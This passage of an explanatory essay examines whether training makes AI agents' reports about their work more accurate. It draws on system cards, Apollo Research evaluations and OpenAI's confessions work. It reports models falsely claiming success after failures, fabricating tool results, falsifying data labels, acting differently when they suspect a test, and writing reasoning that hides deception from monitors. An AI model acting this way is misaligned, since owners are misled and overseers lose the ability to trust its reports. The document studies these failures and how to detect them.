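If the spare machine had been offline, the second message would have begun, "Backup: unverified. The test restore could not run at 02:06." The system would still have delayed the upgrade, even if the backup was perfect, because it treats "unknown" as a reason to stop.

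The harness passes the row count to the agent. The agent runs the export on its own, sees the password error and asks the owner for a new password. The second backup restores correctly, and the harness allows the upgrade and the restart. The final message reads, "Backup: confirmed by test restore at 02:31, 48,210 of 48,210 rows. Upgrade: confirmed at 02:44. Restart: confirmed at 02:47 and 02:52."

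To do this, the owner needed a spare machine and time for two test restores, and she now has a second copy of her customers' data to protect or delete. The row count also doesn't check what the rows contain. If the export had replaced every address with a blank, the count would still have matched and the message would still have read "confirmed". To catch that, she would have to add a comparison of the contents, such as a checksum for each table, before the next backup.

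## Can training make the reports more accurate?

Developers can also train the model to report more accurately, which could improve even the claims that no post-condition covers. OpenAI has published three methods and measured most of the results itself, on its own models. Some of OpenAI's tests concern the agent's tools, which are part of its infrastructure, while others concern code or honesty in general.

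### Breaking the tools on purpose

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, describes the most direct method. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. In some tasks, the trainers disabled a tool such as the web browser or made it return error codes. Others were programming tasks that needed network access the agent didn't have, or questions about an image that wasn't there.

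Training can reverse the incentive to claim success after a failure if trainers break a tool on purpose and reward the agent for reporting that it failed. Because the trainers broke the tool, they know that a claim to have used it successfully is false.

OpenAI compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3, the model that had claimed to phone a coffee shop:

| Test (% of responses judged deceptive) | o3 | GPT-5 |
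|---|---|---|
| Programming task with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |
| Broken browsing tool | 61 | 11 |
| Question about a missing image | 87 | 9 |

These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the training tasks. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this training. GPT-5 still failed to disclose a broken file-reading tool in most runs of Guo and colleagues' independent tests, many of which required an answer in a fixed format. A model may learn to mention a broken browser in an open-ended reply and still give only the letter when the user asks for a one-letter answer.

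OpenAI also used a monitor that read the models' written reasoning to check conversations representative of ordinary use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate labelled set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. A smaller share of its flags may be correct in ordinary use if deception is rarer there than in the labelled set. The flags also covered every kind of deception, including a failure to cite sources, so the 4.8% and 2.1% figures are not rates of false status reports.

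GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one outside test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave each model a goal and recorded whether it reported a false value. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs and o3 in none. When the goal was worded more strongly, the rates were 21% and 1%, and GPT-5 also stood by the false value when audited in 18% of runs. However, o3 was more deceptive on Apollo's other tests and on average.

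Rewarding admissions could also produce false fault reports. If every training task were impossible, a model that always claimed to have failed would get full marks. Trainers can prevent this by mixing in tasks that the model can finish and penalising false admissions on those tasks. But the tests in the table count only failures to admit a problem, so they would not show whether a model had begun to report problems too readily. Wang, Wang and Wu found that the much newer GPT-6 Astra often understated its progress on customers' phone problems. No evidence links this to honesty training, but an agent that did the same might report a finished restore as unfinished, and the owner might run it again and overwrite newer data.

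### Training on written rules

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published results for a more general method, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read a written specification and reason about it before acting. The specification prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. It also required the model to report breaches, to share its reasoning and actions with people without being asked, and to treat doubtful cases as breaches.

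Broken-tool training rewards agents for admitting a particular kind of failure. Deliberative alignment aims to make agents honest in situations that their training didn't include. For example, an agent that skipped a test restore should say so because the rules require openness, even if it has never seen a task about backups.

The researchers measured covert actions, which they defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". After training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a smaller model. Different people built the training tasks and the 26 evaluations, which contained more than 180 environments.

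Covert actions include more than deliberately false status reports. An agent that hid a relevant document from its owner would count, even if everything it said was true, but an agent that misread a backup log would not, because the error wasn't deliberate. A second test, of realistic ChatGPT conversations, is closer to the subject because it includes cases where the model falsely claims to have fixed a user's code. In that test, training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller than in the first test, and warned against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently.

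Rare but serious failures remained after training. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they inserted them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when an agent is doing real work. Both models are old now, and the result is mainly useful as evidence that the method can have a large effect on tests it wasn't trained on.

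### Rewarding a separate, honest account

With both of these methods, the same message has to satisfy the user and admit any failure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate these tasks. After the model answers, it receives a further instruction to write a "confession", which lists what the answer should have done, whether it did each of those things, and anything the model was unsure about.

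A separate grader scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more if it reports the cheating.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which made the letter appear to meet the requirement, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

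OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it hid depends on how often it broke instructions. If it broke them in 40% of cases, it hid 11% of its violations (4.4 ÷ 40), but if it broke them in 10%, it hid 44%.

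These confessions should be better evidence than the ones people extract after an incident. The request is the same after good and bad answers, so the model can't infer from it that something went wrong, and the grader scores accuracy, so a false admission also lowers the model's score. But almost all the missed violations came from real confusion, often because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. An agent that saw a timeout and claimed success anyway might confess, but one whose backup script showed no error when an export failed would sincerely confirm that it had made the backup.

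OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computation and data. The method reveals misbehaviour but does not prevent it, so an owner would still receive the false report and also need to read the confession.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests directly relevant to status reports. One gives agents programming tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counts misleading final messages, including false claims about completed actions, access to tools, checks and work still running in the background. The other asks the model a question that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts final messages that don't mention this.

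OpenAI's text compares models by ratio, at their highest reasoning setting:

| Comparison | Misleading programming reports | Undisclosed broken search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-6 Astra | 4 times as many | 10 times as many |
| GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-6 Sol | nearly 8 times | nearly 16 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna against GPT-6 Luna | more than 3 times | nearly 3 times |

The last two rows come from slightly updated versions of the tests, so they don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. An owner also can't tell from a ratio how often to expect a false report, since a fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual instructions against deception, so the models may behave better in its products than they did here.

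A third measurement used 54,218 past programming tasks from inside OpenAI. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor gave 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of Sol's a low-severity flag, a category that includes overclaiming success. Astra was flagged less often than Sol for deception and concealed uncertainty, but more often for searching for credentials. The tasks are closer to ordinary work than the other two tests, but because the tools were simulated, the results are limited evidence of how the models report on real machines.

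Outside organisations have checked only part of this. Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In answer to some follow-up questions, it repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra for unauthorised attacks and sabotage, but not for false status reports.

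For Anthropic's models, the closest test is the one with requests for tools the model doesn't have, in which Claude Mythos Preview still made something up about 15% of the time. In a companion set of 500 prompts that referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders, it avoided inventing the missing material 93.8% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The scores don't show which part of its training produced these results.

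Users have reported a failure that neither set of prompts covers. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent page, collects complaints that the model reported output from tools that had never run or had been cancelled. In one complaint, the harness had cancelled some of the tool calls in a simultaneous batch. User complaints can't show how often this happens, but a model that does well when a tool is plainly absent could still fail when only some calls in a batch return results.

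### Could training produce falsehoods that are harder to detect?

Training can only penalise the false reports that a grader catches. If it removes those and leaves the others, or turns one kind into the other, the measured rate falls even though owners may still be misled. With invented figures, suppose 10% of an agent's reports are false and the grader catches 8 of every 10 false ones. Training then reduces the detected false reports from 8% of all reports to 1%:

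| What happened to the other 7% | Detected | Undetected | All false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All became honest | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Half became honest and half became harder to detect | 1% | 5.5% | 6.5% |

The developer measures 1% in both cases. OpenAI raised this problem about its own result, writing that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it.

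The confessions experiment shows that the worry is justified for ordinary answers. OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The answers' scores from the weak grader rose, while their scores from a stronger grader fell. But the confessions became more honest, even though an equally weak grader scored them. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account with evidence is easier to produce than a consistent invented one. The result is encouraging, but it may not hold for a more capable model, or for a claim as short as "the backup ran", which is easy to invent.

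The list of known deceptive behaviours has also grown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card kept the tests from GPT-5 and added tests for two behaviours that researchers had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A fixed set of tests can miss new forms of deception, although these additions don't show that training against the old forms caused the new ones.

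Astra's written reasoning is also less useful for catching deception than that of earlier models. OpenAI found that it contained less incriminating information and that Astra could control it better. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about what to write there 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the kind of monitoring that OpenAI used to confirm GPT-5's improvement in ordinary use. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly train the reasoning to look good and is still investigating the cause, so the finding isn't evidence that honesty training taught Astra to hide falsehoods. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's view that some of the model's better behaviour is good news rather than a warning sign.

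When agents report on infrastructure, developers can often test whether training has made the reports more accurate or has taught the agents to hide falsehoods from the checks. They could train with one set of checks and test with another that the training never used, such as restoring the files on a machine the agent can't reach. If false reports fell by the same amount under both sets, the agents probably wouldn't be hiding falsehoods. This only applies to claims that somebody can check and to agents that don't recognise the test.

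### Where training helps and a check cannot

Some useful reports cover things that no post-condition checks. An agent may notice that a disk is getting slower, read only half of a configuration file, or choose the older of two backups because the newer one looked odd. A log of tool calls won't show what the agent was unsure about, and the owner may never learn of any of these things unless the agent mentions them. Training can make such disclosures more common in every deployment, including those where nobody has the time or access to build a verifier.

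Training can't supply information that the agent never received, such as the password error that the backup script discarded in the earlier example. Even if training makes false reports less common, the owner still needs a check to tell whether a particular report is true. If an agent's false backup reports fell from 20 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the owner still wouldn't know which five were false.

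Training an agent to report more accurately can even leave its owner worse off if the owner stops checking as a result. In the earlier example, an independent check reduced the share of false success reports from 7% to 0.35%. If training cut the original 7% to 1.75% and the owner then dropped the check, five times as many false reports would get through as with the check alone. With both the training and the check, the share would be about 0.09%.
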